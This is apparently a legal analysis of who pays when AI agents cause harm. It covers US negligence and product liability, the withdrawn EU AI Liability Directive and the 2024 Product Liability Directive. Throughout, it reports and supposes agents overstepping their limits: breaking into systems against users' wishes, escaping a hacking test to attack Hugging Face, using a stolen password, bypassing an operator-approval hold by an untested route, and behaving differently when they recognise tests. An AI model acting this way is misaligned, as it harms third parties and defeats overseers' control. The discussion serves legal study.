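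The broad description is harder to reject because of published evidence such as *SNARE*'s results and the break-ins that four developers have confirmed since July 2026. Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York now require large developers to publish plans for guarding against models that commit cyberattacks or thefts on their own. A developer with such a plan can hardly claim that it never considered the possibility. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

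In the accounting case, a firm that uses an agent for quarterly reports could say that its situation was quite different from the break-ins at Hugging Face, which happened in a hacking test with the safeguards off. *SNARE* would be harder to dismiss, because its tasks were ordinary office and programming work. Courts also judge a defendant by what it should have known when it acted, so a small firm that deployed an agent in January 2026 has a better excuse than one that did so in December. OpenAI could not use the lack of public examples as an excuse, because it had its own warnings from May and June.

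Plaintiffs are already citing OpenAI's disclosures in lawsuits against it. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, mostly alleging that it misled the public about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite the company's admissions about Hugging Face as evidence that agents may commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. Iowa added a count over the testing of autonomous agents.

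Foreseeability works differently in cases of misuse, where the unpredictable party is a person. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument is harder to apply when the danger came from the developer's own model.

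### Raine v. OpenAI

Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. In practice, developers say that they were careful. Ramakrishnan thinks the unpredictability argument would backfire, because a developer that released a model despite a serious risk it could not reduce might have to pay punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant was reckless. Weil disagrees with him about whether negligence law can apply to the decision to release a model at all.

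The best-known example is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT coached him, and their claims include negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the precaution may have been only a small burden, and it might have prevented a death. The family also alleges that Altman moved up the release of the model, GPT-4o, to beat a Google launch by one day, which cut months of planned safety testing to a week.

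In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI says it "took reasonable steps", including thorough testing before and after release, and that GPT-4o passed mental health tests. It also disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for several years before he used it.

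Passing a test is good evidence of care only if the test resembled the conversations that later went wrong. The family's allegation about the shortened schedule matters here because a week of testing may not have been enough to find behavior that appears only after months of use.

The one claim about unpredictability in OpenAI's answer concerns the user. LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death* reports that the company pleaded "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Insurance Journal (2025). If Edelson can prove that, the case is less about misaligned behavior than about a product that worked as designed.

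*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits over ChatGPT and paused them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). On August 4, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. In October, lawyers for four more people filed suits that they expect to be coordinated with the others.

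### Harm that negligence law does not cover

Negligence law has always covered deaths, but the harm that AI agents do will often be financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan finds that victims of those losses may have no claim, even against a developer that was plainly careless.

In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent decides to defraud a stranger. The developer never tested it for any tendency to commit fraud. Under the ordinary rule, the stranger cannot recover from the developer, because people generally have no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss to someone with whom they have no special relationship. In the classic case, from New York in 1931, accountants carelessly approved a company's books, and a lender relied on their report and lost money. The court rejected the lender's negligence claim.

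Ramakrishnan compares the fraudulent agent to a stock trader's escaped parrot that repeats remarks about the market. If a passerby invests on the parrot's advice and loses money, the trader owes nothing. The rule does not distinguish this case from the developer's, though most people would think the two are very different. It also leaves gaps for emotional harm, such as a child's distress after sexualized conversations with a chatbot.

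In another of his examples, which closely resembles the accounting case, a model repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it, and the owner spends a lot of money investigating and securing the system. Tort law offers the owner no remedy. Much of what Hugging Face spent after the July attack would probably be unrecoverable in tort for the same reason, however careless OpenAI was.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts fill these gaps with a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes, or deliberate civil wrongs such as fraud, if a person did them. In the database case, a court would take its description of the forbidden conduct from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The supplier would no longer have to show that anyone intended the login, only that the developer was careless in letting its agent log in.

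He considers and rejects broader duties. A general duty to avoid causing financial loss through fraud could make a programming teacher liable if a student later commits fraud, and a general duty to avoid causing severe distress could make a developer liable for retiring a chatbot that its users had grown attached to.

The narrower duty has some precedent. In 2023, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known from his past behavior that he might. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely financial. Ramakrishnan argues that developers are in a similar position, since leading models have already deceived people in tests, and that developers have a closer connection to the wrong because they made the agent rather than merely hiring it. Copies of a model are far more alike than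 two employees are, so evidence about one copy is fairly good evidence about the rest. This weakens the possible objection that the bank had warnings about one particular man, while test results show only a general tendency.

Courts would still have to create this duty, and some may prefer to leave that to legislatures. The duty would also require only reasonable care, so a developer that had taken every worthwhile precaution would not be liable to the supplier.

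### Misbehavior as evidence of carelessness

Even where a duty exists, the victim has to prove that the developer breached it. The supplier has never seen the developer's training records or test results. It could obtain them through a lawsuit, but it would need an expert to explain them. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent experts used to work for the leading AI companies or rely on them for access to models. He doesn't expect most good claims to fail for this reason, but he worries that the cost and uncertainty will reduce victims' settlements and deter some from suing.

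Negligence per se is one existing way to make breach easier to prove. It treats a defendant's violation of a safety law as a breach, so it doesn't help plaintiffs when the developer broke no such law. Plaintiffs rely on it in four of the eight ChatGPT cases covered by the motion to coordinate them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

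A more general method is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a shop's upper window onto a passerby. He could not say what the shop's workers had done wrong, but the court ruled for him because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless. Some courts require that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Others ask whether accidents of that type ordinarily result from carelessness by people in the defendant's position. Ramakrishnan thinks the second test suits AI better, because control over a model does little to show whether its developer was careful.

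He would build on it with what he calls a behavioral malfunction doctrine. A victim who proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without any further evidence of carelessness. Courts could define a malfunction as behavior that:

- would be a crime or an intentional civil wrong if a person did it
- violates clear expectations of safety
- goes against the developer's own specific intentions for the model

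The accounting agent's login would probably meet all three definitions. The last would cover most misaligned behavior.

In a weaker form of the doctrine, the jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction but would not have to. In a stronger form, the jury would have to find for the victim unless the developer proved that it was careful. Either form would matter most to someone like the supplier. Hugging Face would need it less, because OpenAI and the outside researchers have already published so much about what went wrong.

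### Does the doctrine invent a fault?

According to the presupposition argument, when an AI causes harm and nobody was careless, a system based on fault will either ignore the harm or make up a failing to explain it. A rule that infers carelessness from the AI's misbehavior looks like an example of making up a failing.

Ramakrishnan defends the inference as usually correct. In his view, an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But the developer may have taken every worthwhile precaution, and the supplier may have been one of the ten unlucky victims.

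We can estimate how likely that is from the earlier figures. A developer that takes no precautions has 100 break-ins in ten million jobs, and a careful one has ten. If careful and careless developers run equal numbers of jobs, careless ones cause 100 of every 110 break-ins, so a jury that blames the developer will be right 91% of the time. If careful developers run 95% of the jobs, careless ones cause only about a third of the break-ins, and the jury will usually be wrong. If no known precaution makes any difference, a break-in is not evidence of carelessness.

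So the inference is reasonable for behavior that developers know how to prevent but sometimes don't bother to. It is weakest for new kinds of misbehavior that nobody yet knows how to prevent, which are the cases the presupposition argument concerns. It will also become less reliable as more developers take good precautions.

The doctrine does not treat every malfunction as carelessness, because a developer can still answer with evidence of its precautions, as OpenAI did in *Raine*. How much this protects careful developers depends on the jury. Ramakrishnan expects that under these rules a developer would keep a "meaningful (albeit small)" chance of escaping liability. If the chance is small even for developers that were careful, courts will call them negligent and make them pay for harm that was not their fault. If juries do accept good evidence of care, careful developers will not be wrongly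 found negligent, but the people their systems harm will go uncompensated.

Either way, the argument's first step holds for negligence, because no one has to pay unless someone failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's doctrine changes who has to produce the evidence. He accepts that it would bring negligence closer to strict liability, and that victims might do less to uncover companies' wrongdoing if they no longer had to prove it. He answers that it would be unfair to make people with good claims pay for investigations that benefit everyone else. Victims would also still have a reason to investigate, because proof of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages.

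In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. In the worked example, the prospect of a negligence claim gives the developer good reason to prevent ninety of the hundred break-ins. The other ten victims would receive $80,000 each only if a jury mistakenly found the developer negligent.

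## The presumption of causality in the withdrawn EU AI Liability Directive

Ramakrishnan's doctrine would let a jury infer carelessness from an AI's misbehavior. The law that the European Commission proposed in September 2022 was instead meant for victims who can show that a company was careless, but not that its carelessness made the AI do what it did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and since the break-ins of 2026 some members of the European Parliament (MEPs) have wanted it back.

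Under the fault-based rules of most EU countries, as in American negligence law, a victim must prove that the defendant's fault caused the damage. According to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), this may be "excessively difficult, if not impossible" to prove when an AI system comes between the fault and the damage. Suppose the supplier in the accounting case learns that the developer never tested how its agent behaves at login pages. The supplier can use its own records to show what the break-in cost, but it must also prove that the agent would have left the password alone if the developer had run the test. Nobody can determine this directly from the model, and hiring an expert to investigate could cost more than the $80,000 the supplier lost.

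The causal link has two parts, one from the fault to the AI's output and one from the output to the damage. The Commission wanted courts to presume the first and leave the victim to prove the second. An output can be anything the system produces, including a command to another machine.

Both companies and individuals could have used the presumption, for any type of damage that national law compensates. If a supplier had lost only money, its claim might therefore still have failed in some countries. The proposal did not cover cases in which an AI only gives advice and a person acts on it. If the agent had only told the accountant about the password and she had logged in herself, the supplier could have traced the loss to her without the presumption.

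### What Article 4 required

Under Article 4, a court would presume the link between the fault and the output if three conditions were met:

1. The defendant, or someone it answers for, breached a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". The claimant has to prove the breach, unless the court presumes it because the defendant withheld evidence. Ignoring safety instructions would count if somebody was injured, but failing to file a form with a regulator would not.
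2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach influenced the output. The Commission's example is a company that should have kept its system within a certain area of operation and did not, where the damage happened outside that area.
3. The claimant proves that the output caused the damage.

The defendant could then rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

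Article 4 would still require a claimant to show that the fault probably mattered, but the court would not have to be as sure of the link as it normally does. In the earlier worked example, monitoring software would have stopped 60 of the accounting agent's 100 break-ins. If the developer carelessly left it out, each victim can show only a 60% chance that the software would have saved them. That would not satisfy a German court, which normally has to be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt. Under Article 4, 60% would probably be enough. The developer would then have to pay all 100 victims, except any whose break-in it could show the software would have missed.

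If the missing safeguard would have stopped only five of the 100, the claimants should not get the presumption. The Commission did not say what number between five and 60 would be enough.

### High-risk and other systems

The rules depended on the type of system and who was using it. The proposal called a deployer a "user", as early drafts of the AI Act did.

| Defendant | What counts as fault | When the court presumes the link |
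|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Breaching the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, or failing to correct or withdraw a faulty system at once | Unless the provider shows that the claimant can reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove it |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Mainly ignoring the instructions for use, failing to monitor or suspend the system, or giving it irrelevant data | Unless the deployer shows the same |
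| Provider or deployer of any other system | Breaching any duty under EU or national law that protects against the damage | Only if the court finds that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving it |
| Person using AI privately | Breaching such a duty | Only if they materially interfered with how the system operated, or failed to set conditions they were required and able to set |

An agent that writes quarterly reports is not a high-risk system, so the supplier would have to persuade the judge that proving the causal link was excessively difficult. The supplier would have a good chance, because the Commission gave autonomy and opacity as reasons for such difficulty.

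The exception for high-risk systems was meant to reward providers for keeping good records and sharing them. Such a provider could argue that the claimant was able to prove causation without the presumption. Records would be less helpful for proving causation in cases of misaligned behavior than in cases of ordinary fault, because a log can show every command an agent gave without showing whether a better-trained agent would have given the same ones.

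### Court-ordered disclosure

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep detailed records but gives injured people no right to see them. Article 3 of the proposal would have let courts order providers and deployers to disclose these records. People could have asked for an order before suing, to find out whom to sue and whether a claim was worth bringing. They would first have had to ask the company for the records and be refused, and to give the court enough evidence to make a claim plausible. The court could have ordered only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and would have had to protect trade secrets.

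If a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. Suppose a provider were ordered to produce its safety tests and said it had deleted them. The court would presume that the tests were inadequate. If inadequate testing was reasonably likely to have influenced what the agent did, the court would also presume that it did. The claimant would then have to prove only that the agent caused the damage.

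This is as close as the proposal came to making a company pay without proof that anyone was careless, and the company could still rebut both presumptions. The supplier could not have used Article 3, because it applied only to high-risk systems.

### One injury, with and without a fault

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that controls the valves in a town's water supply, a high-risk use under the AI Act. The water utility tells the agent to keep the pressure steady. To do that, the agent needs to open a valve that only the maintenance crew's account can open. It finds the crew's password in a shared file, uses it without anyone telling it to, and opens the valve. Water rushes into an empty pipe and breaks a repair worker's leg.

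In one version of the story, the provider's engineers had planned to hold every unusual command until an operator approved it, but the company released the agent without this safeguard or any substitute. The AI Act requires the provider to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. The worker sues, and the court orders the provider to disclose its design records.

- The records show the missing hold, which breaches a duty meant to protect people's safety.
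- The hold would have put the command in front of an operator, so its absence is reasonably likely to have influenced what the agent did.
- The valve's log and the medical report show that the command caused the injury.

The court presumes that the agent opened the valve because the hold was missing, so the worker doesn't have to prove what the agent would have done with the hold in place. To rebut the presumption, the provider has to show that the hold would have made no difference. It might argue that an agent that would use a stolen password would also have found a way around the hold, but it would need evidence that this was more than possible.

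In the other version, the provider built the hold, tested it thoroughly and met every other requirement. The agent got around the hold by sending its command through the crew's handheld controller, a route that no reasonable test would have found. The worker has the same broken leg and gets the same kinds of records, which now show that the provider complied. He can easily prove that the agent's command injured him, but the presumption only links a fault to an output. Because the provider was not at fault, the presumption does not apply, and the provider wins without having to rebut it.

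The worker's one remaining argument is that an agent that steals passwords obviously lacks the "appropriate level" of robustness that the AI Act requires. If a court agreed, it would be inferring fault from the misbehavior, much as courts do under *res ipsa loquitur*. But "appropriate" does not mean perfect, and the proposal would have required courts to take the provider's risk management into account. Under the AI Act, that risk management may leave some risk that the provider judges acceptable. The worker could also sue the utility, but he would face the same difficulty if the utility had followed the instructions and monitored the agent properly.

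The presupposition argument is therefore correct about this proposal. The Commission described the fault that a claimant must establish as "a human act or omission" that fails to meet a duty of care. Article 4 does not create fault where nobody has breached such a duty, so it does not help the victim in that case.

The Commission could defend this result because its stated aim was to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. If an ordinary mechanical valve had failed even though everyone was careful, the worker could not have won a fault-based claim either. But the same fault rule protects people harmed by AI less well if AI agents cause harm that is nobody's fault more often than valves do, as Matthias expected of learning machines.

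The attack on Hugging Face is more like the version with the missing hold. If these rules had applied, Hugging Face could have argued that OpenAI was careless to let the test continue on June 27 or to restart testing on July 7. OpenAI could have replied that it had closed the agents' first route out and that they escaped by another. Normally Hugging Face would have to prove that a longer pause would have prevented the attack. If a court had applied the presumption, OpenAI would have had to prove that the attack would have happened even with a longer pause. Hugging Face would still have had to prove the carelessness, and Article 3 would not have helped because OpenAI's hacking test did not involve a high-risk system.

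### Too much for companies, too little for victims

The Commission received 233 responses when it consulted the public before drafting the proposal. Citizens, consumer groups and academics strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, which most businesses considered disproportionate. Businesses also warned against shifting the whole burden of proof to defendants. The Commission chose presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" and planned to reconsider strict liability five years after the directive took effect. It reasoned that AI products capable of harming the public at large were "not yet widely available on the market".

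Some critics thought that even this asked too much of companies. The German think tank cep objected to the exception for high-risk systems, under which a defendant had to prove that the claimant could get enough evidence and expertise. cep said that proving this could be "a very difficult hurdle" and that it was unclear how much evidence would be enough.

Others thought the proposal did too little for victims. The European Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, and two studies for its legal affairs committee moved the debate back toward that approach. Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, criticized the Commission for cutting short its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. He discussed a mixture of strict and fault-based rules, and recommended extending the directive to general-purpose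 AI and other "high-impact" systems, which would have brought it closer to covering the models behind the 2026 break-ins. He also recommended eventually replacing the directive with a regulation on liability for all software.

Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, was much harsher. He argued that a claimant would face an expensive fight over disclosure, in which the defendant could stall, or hide useful documents among useless ones. In return, the claimant would gain a rebuttable presumption covering only half of the causal link.

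He also doubted that the presumption covered the harder part of proving causation. In his example, a partly self-driving car leaves the road and hits a parked vehicle. The parked vehicle's owner has to prove that the AI's output caused the damage, but the driver may have switched the system off or ignored its warnings. If the court treats the whole car as the AI system, the proof is trivial, and the rule comes close to strict liability. If the court separates the driver's role from the AI's, the owner must reconstruct the accident, the kind of burden the Commission wanted to remove.

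This objection is strong where people and machines share control but weaker for agents that work alone, because the supplier's login records and the valve's log show fairly clearly what the agent did. The difficult question is then why the agent did it, and the presumption would have helped with that.

Bertolini compared four options. He considered keeping the directive unchanged even worse than withdrawing it, because a weak law would stand in the way of a better one. A clear fault rule for high-risk systems would be an improvement, but he preferred strict liability for a single operator, whoever controls the system and profits from it, because some harm will happen despite careful design and victims should not bear its cost. Under that rule, the repair worker would be compensated in both versions of the story if he proved that the agent injured him.

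### The withdrawal

Work on the proposal stopped while the EU negotiated the AI Act and resumed in July 2024, when the Commission sent a version that matched the Act's wording. That October, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024) reported that national governments found Article 4 complex and some of its concepts unclear. The Council's Hungarian presidency offered a much shorter draft, which removed the separate rules for high-risk systems, the exceptions and the phrase "reasonably likely". The presumption still applied only "in the case of fault", so this draft would not have helped the worker injured by the careful provider's agent either.

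On February 11, 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work program. The official reason was that it did not foresee an agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*. The Commission said it would assess whether to present a revised proposal or take another approach. The announcement surprised people still working on the text. The Parliament's legal affairs committee had held a hearing less than two weeks earlier, and its lead negotiator, the German conservative Axel Voss, was aiming for a final vote in February 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

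Voss and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei asked the Commission to bring back an updated version. But the Parliament was divided too, and its internal market committee voted 32 to 15 on May 20, 2025, to reject the text, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission formalized the withdrawal on October 6 by publishing it in the EU's Official Journal. In December, the legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

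The lack of agreement may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* also mentions pressure from large technology companies after the 2024 American election, but adds that the directive was "always on shaky ground in Europe".

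### What national courts can still infer

Without the directive, fault-based claims depend on the laws of 27 countries. Nannini argues in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that this is harder for European companies, which now have to follow many sets of rules instead of one.

Judges can still infer a causal link from the facts. German courts draw such inferences when events follow a typical course. If one car rear-ends another, they assume the driver behind was following too closely or not paying attention, unless that driver shows that something unusual may have happened. French and Italian judges may rely on inferences that are serious, precise and consistent with one another. A judge in any of these countries could conclude that the missing hold on the water agent's commands led to the injury.

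But such inferences depend on experience. Courts have seen thousands of rear-end collisions but hardly any AI agents that steal passwords, so the typical course of events is difficult to establish for such agents. In 2022 the Commission worried that judges would adapt their rules case by case to reach a fair result, and that companies would be unable to predict the outcome or insure against it.

National law can also go further than the directive would have. German courts sometimes infer fault itself, as in the collision example. Many countries impose strict liability for particular dangers or make some defendants prove that they were careful. The proposal would have left all these rules in place, so the worker injured by the careful provider's agent might win in one country and lose in another, with or without Article 4.

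Some of the 2022 proposal's ideas survive in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which also contains presumptions. When MEPs called for the AI Liability Directive to be brought back on October 22, 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the revised directive and the AI Act covered certain aspects of liability. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that he blamed the withdrawal on "a big reluctance by the Council". He did not announce a replacement for the withdrawn directive. A week earlier, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Benifei disagrees, because fines under the Act punish a company without compensating anyone it harmed.

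The MEPs who want new rules disagree about what those rules should be. In the October debate, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba asked for the withdrawn directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, and compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. A charger's maker can be liable even if it was careful, so her comparison points toward a rule that would compensate both injured workers, whereas the withdrawn directive's presumption would have helped only one of them.

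## Product liability: misbehavior as a defect

Product liability judges the product a company sold instead of how the company behaved. If a phone charger explodes, its maker may have to pay for the burns even if its factory was well run. The injured person has to show that the charger was unsafe, but not that anyone at the company made a mistake. Product liability therefore looks well suited to cases where an AI system misbehaves even though everyone was careful.

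The EU has had product liability rules since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces them with rules that also cover software. Its preamble calls liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly dividing the risks of modern technology.

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says the new rules cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. National governments have until the same date to write the rules into their own laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive does not bind private companies until a country has done this. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there could only ask the courts to interpret existing national law in light of the directive.

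Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so the new rules don't cover the models behind the 2026 break-ins. But a substantial software update can count as placing a new product on the market, and so can substantial changes that an AI system makes to itself by continuing to learn. An agent first sold in November 2026 could come under the new rules after a large enough update in 2027.

### Who is the manufacturer?

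The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. It explicitly mentions AI systems, and a provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so nobody can sue under these rules over a wrong dose in an e-book. The rules are less clear when a chatbot recommends the wrong dose, because the answer is information but comes from a product. This problem doesn't arise when an AI agent acts rather than gives information, for example by opening a valve.

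A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as its manufacturer, and the developer of the model inside can be liable as the maker of a defective component. The injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies then divide it between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative is liable too. These rules spare the victim much of the difficulty of working out which of the many parties involved was responsible.

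### Is an agent that oversteps defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what the particular victim expected. It must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a company that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for any resulting harm.

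That sentence comes close to making misaligned behavior a defect by definition. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and the sentence follows a passage about products that learn after the sale. Many agents run on models that stay the same between updates, so a developer could argue that its agent had not developed the behavior but had been disposed to take passwords all along. That argument would concede that the product was unsafe from the start, which is the ordinary kind of defect.

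In the earlier example, an agent used a maintenance crew's password to open a water valve, which broke a repair worker's leg. Under fault-based rules, the worker lost if the provider had taken every reasonable precaution. Under the directive, he could argue that people are entitled to expect an agent in charge of water valves not to open one with a password it had no permission to use. The provider's care would not be a defense. A warning in the manual would not be one either, because a company cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

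The provider's best reply is that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. If a self-driving car crashes less often than human drivers do, a court may hesitate to call it defective every time it crashes. The same argument may apply to the agent if it misuses passwords less often than human operators would.

A court can compare a bottle that exploded with the thousands that did not. Copies of a model, however, are all alike, and another copy in the same position might well have opened the valve too. If one copy is defective, all the others are too, including those that have never misbehaved. The preamble allows a court to draw this conclusion about products that require especially high safety, such as life-sustaining medical devices. Judges may be more willing to find a whole model defective for conduct that people consider wrong however rare it is, such as breaking in, than for an occasional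 misjudgment, such as braking too late.

### What the injured person has to prove

Under Article 10 in the Council of the European Union's text, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The court must presume some of this in certain situations:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use.
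- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.
- It presumes either or both if they are excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The preamble lists having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as one example of excessive difficulty. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

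The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The water agent's case is less straightforward, because the utility told it to keep the pressure steady and opening the valve served that purpose. The provider could argue that the agent did not malfunction. But under the directive, a defect depends on the product's safety rather than its fitness for use, which favors the worker.

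This presumption resembles the doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law, in which a jury may infer carelessness from an AI's misbehavior. A developer can still win under his doctrine by proving that it was careful, but under the directive it has to show that the product was not defective or that a defense in Article 11 applies.

### "Nobody could have known"

One of those defenses covers a defect that nobody could have discovered. The manufacturer must prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was not advanced enough to reveal it. If courts accept this defense readily, manufacturers will again be able to avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what an AI would do, even though the victim no longer has to prove fault.

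The defense is narrow because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. For many products, the relevant period also continues after the sale for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that hosts its own model therefore has to keep up with what researchers learn about such models. After *SNARE* and the break-ins of 2026, it would be hard to argue that scientific knowledge was insufficient to discover that agents sometimes use forbidden means.

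The defense also requires that nobody could have discovered the defect, so being unable to fix a discoverable defect is not enough. An English judge made a similar distinction in 2001, under the British law that implemented the 1985 directive. More than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge ruled that the defense was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could have found the virus in a particular bag.

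On that reasoning, a developer that expects a hundred break-ins in ten million jobs has no defense, even though it cannot say which jobs will go wrong. Nor would the developer of a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, even if no available test revealed the problem. Researchers have already reported that models behave differently when they recognize tests, so the general risk is known, as it was with the blood. Courts in the EU do not have to follow the English ruling, and a developer would argue that a hidden tendency in one model is a separate defect that nobody could have discovered.

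The defense is most likely to succeed for a kind of misbehavior that is new to the whole field. As with foreseeability in negligence, the outcome depends largely on how broadly the court describes the behavior. Perhaps nobody knew in April 2026 that agents in separate sandboxes would turn a software service into a message board, but researchers did know that AI systems exploit loopholes to get a reward.

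Countries may also remove the defense, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old rules. Under Article 18, a country can keep such a measure if it notifies the Commission by December 9. It can also adopt a new measure for a specific category of products, which could presumably be AI agents, if the measure serves the public interest and is proportionate.

### Losses outside the directive

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property or data. Property is excluded if the owner uses it exclusively for work, while any professional use excludes data. If an agent ruins a photographer's laptop and deletes the files, she can claim for the family photos but not her clients' pictures, and she can claim for the laptop if she sometimes used it for family photos.

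The supplier in the accounting case gets nothing under the directive because it is a company and because it lost only money, which the directive does not cover by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear an AI agent's losses. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability for damage the directive covers, but this does not help a customer who has lost only money.

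Claims of that kind depend on national law. In *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal*, Rimkute argues that EU law will still help some claimants, because national courts must not make it excessively difficult to get compensation for a breach of the AI Act. Courts would then have to accept circumstantial evidence of fault or causation, which is close to what the withdrawn AI Liability Directive was meant to achieve. This argument helps the supplier little, because it requires a breach of the Act, and the Act's main safety duties do not apply to the accounting agent.

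### The American tests for a defective design

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* lists three kinds of claim: that the maker built the product badly, designed it badly, or failed to warn users. A claim over an exploding bottle is usually the first kind, because the bottle differs from what its maker planned. Claims about a model's behavior are more likely to concern its design, since every copy of the model is the same.

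American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. Many states require the victim to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. In California, once the victim shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

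The risk-utility test would give much the same result as negligence for the accounting agent. Monitoring software prevents more loss than it costs, so an agent without it is defective. If the developer adds both worthwhile precautions, ten break-ins remain, and the only other option is to have a person watch every job, which costs far more than it saves. A jury that followed the figures would find no defect, and the victims of those ten break-ins would again lose their claims. Ramakrishnan notes more generally that this test is close to negligence, although lawyers often call product liability strict.

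The consumer expectations test could help those ten, because few people expect an agent to log in under a stranger's name. But California applies this test only when everyday experience has taught a product's users how safe it should be, and most people have little experience with agents. The supplier's claim would also fail under either test, because American product liability, like the EU's, generally does not cover purely financial loss.

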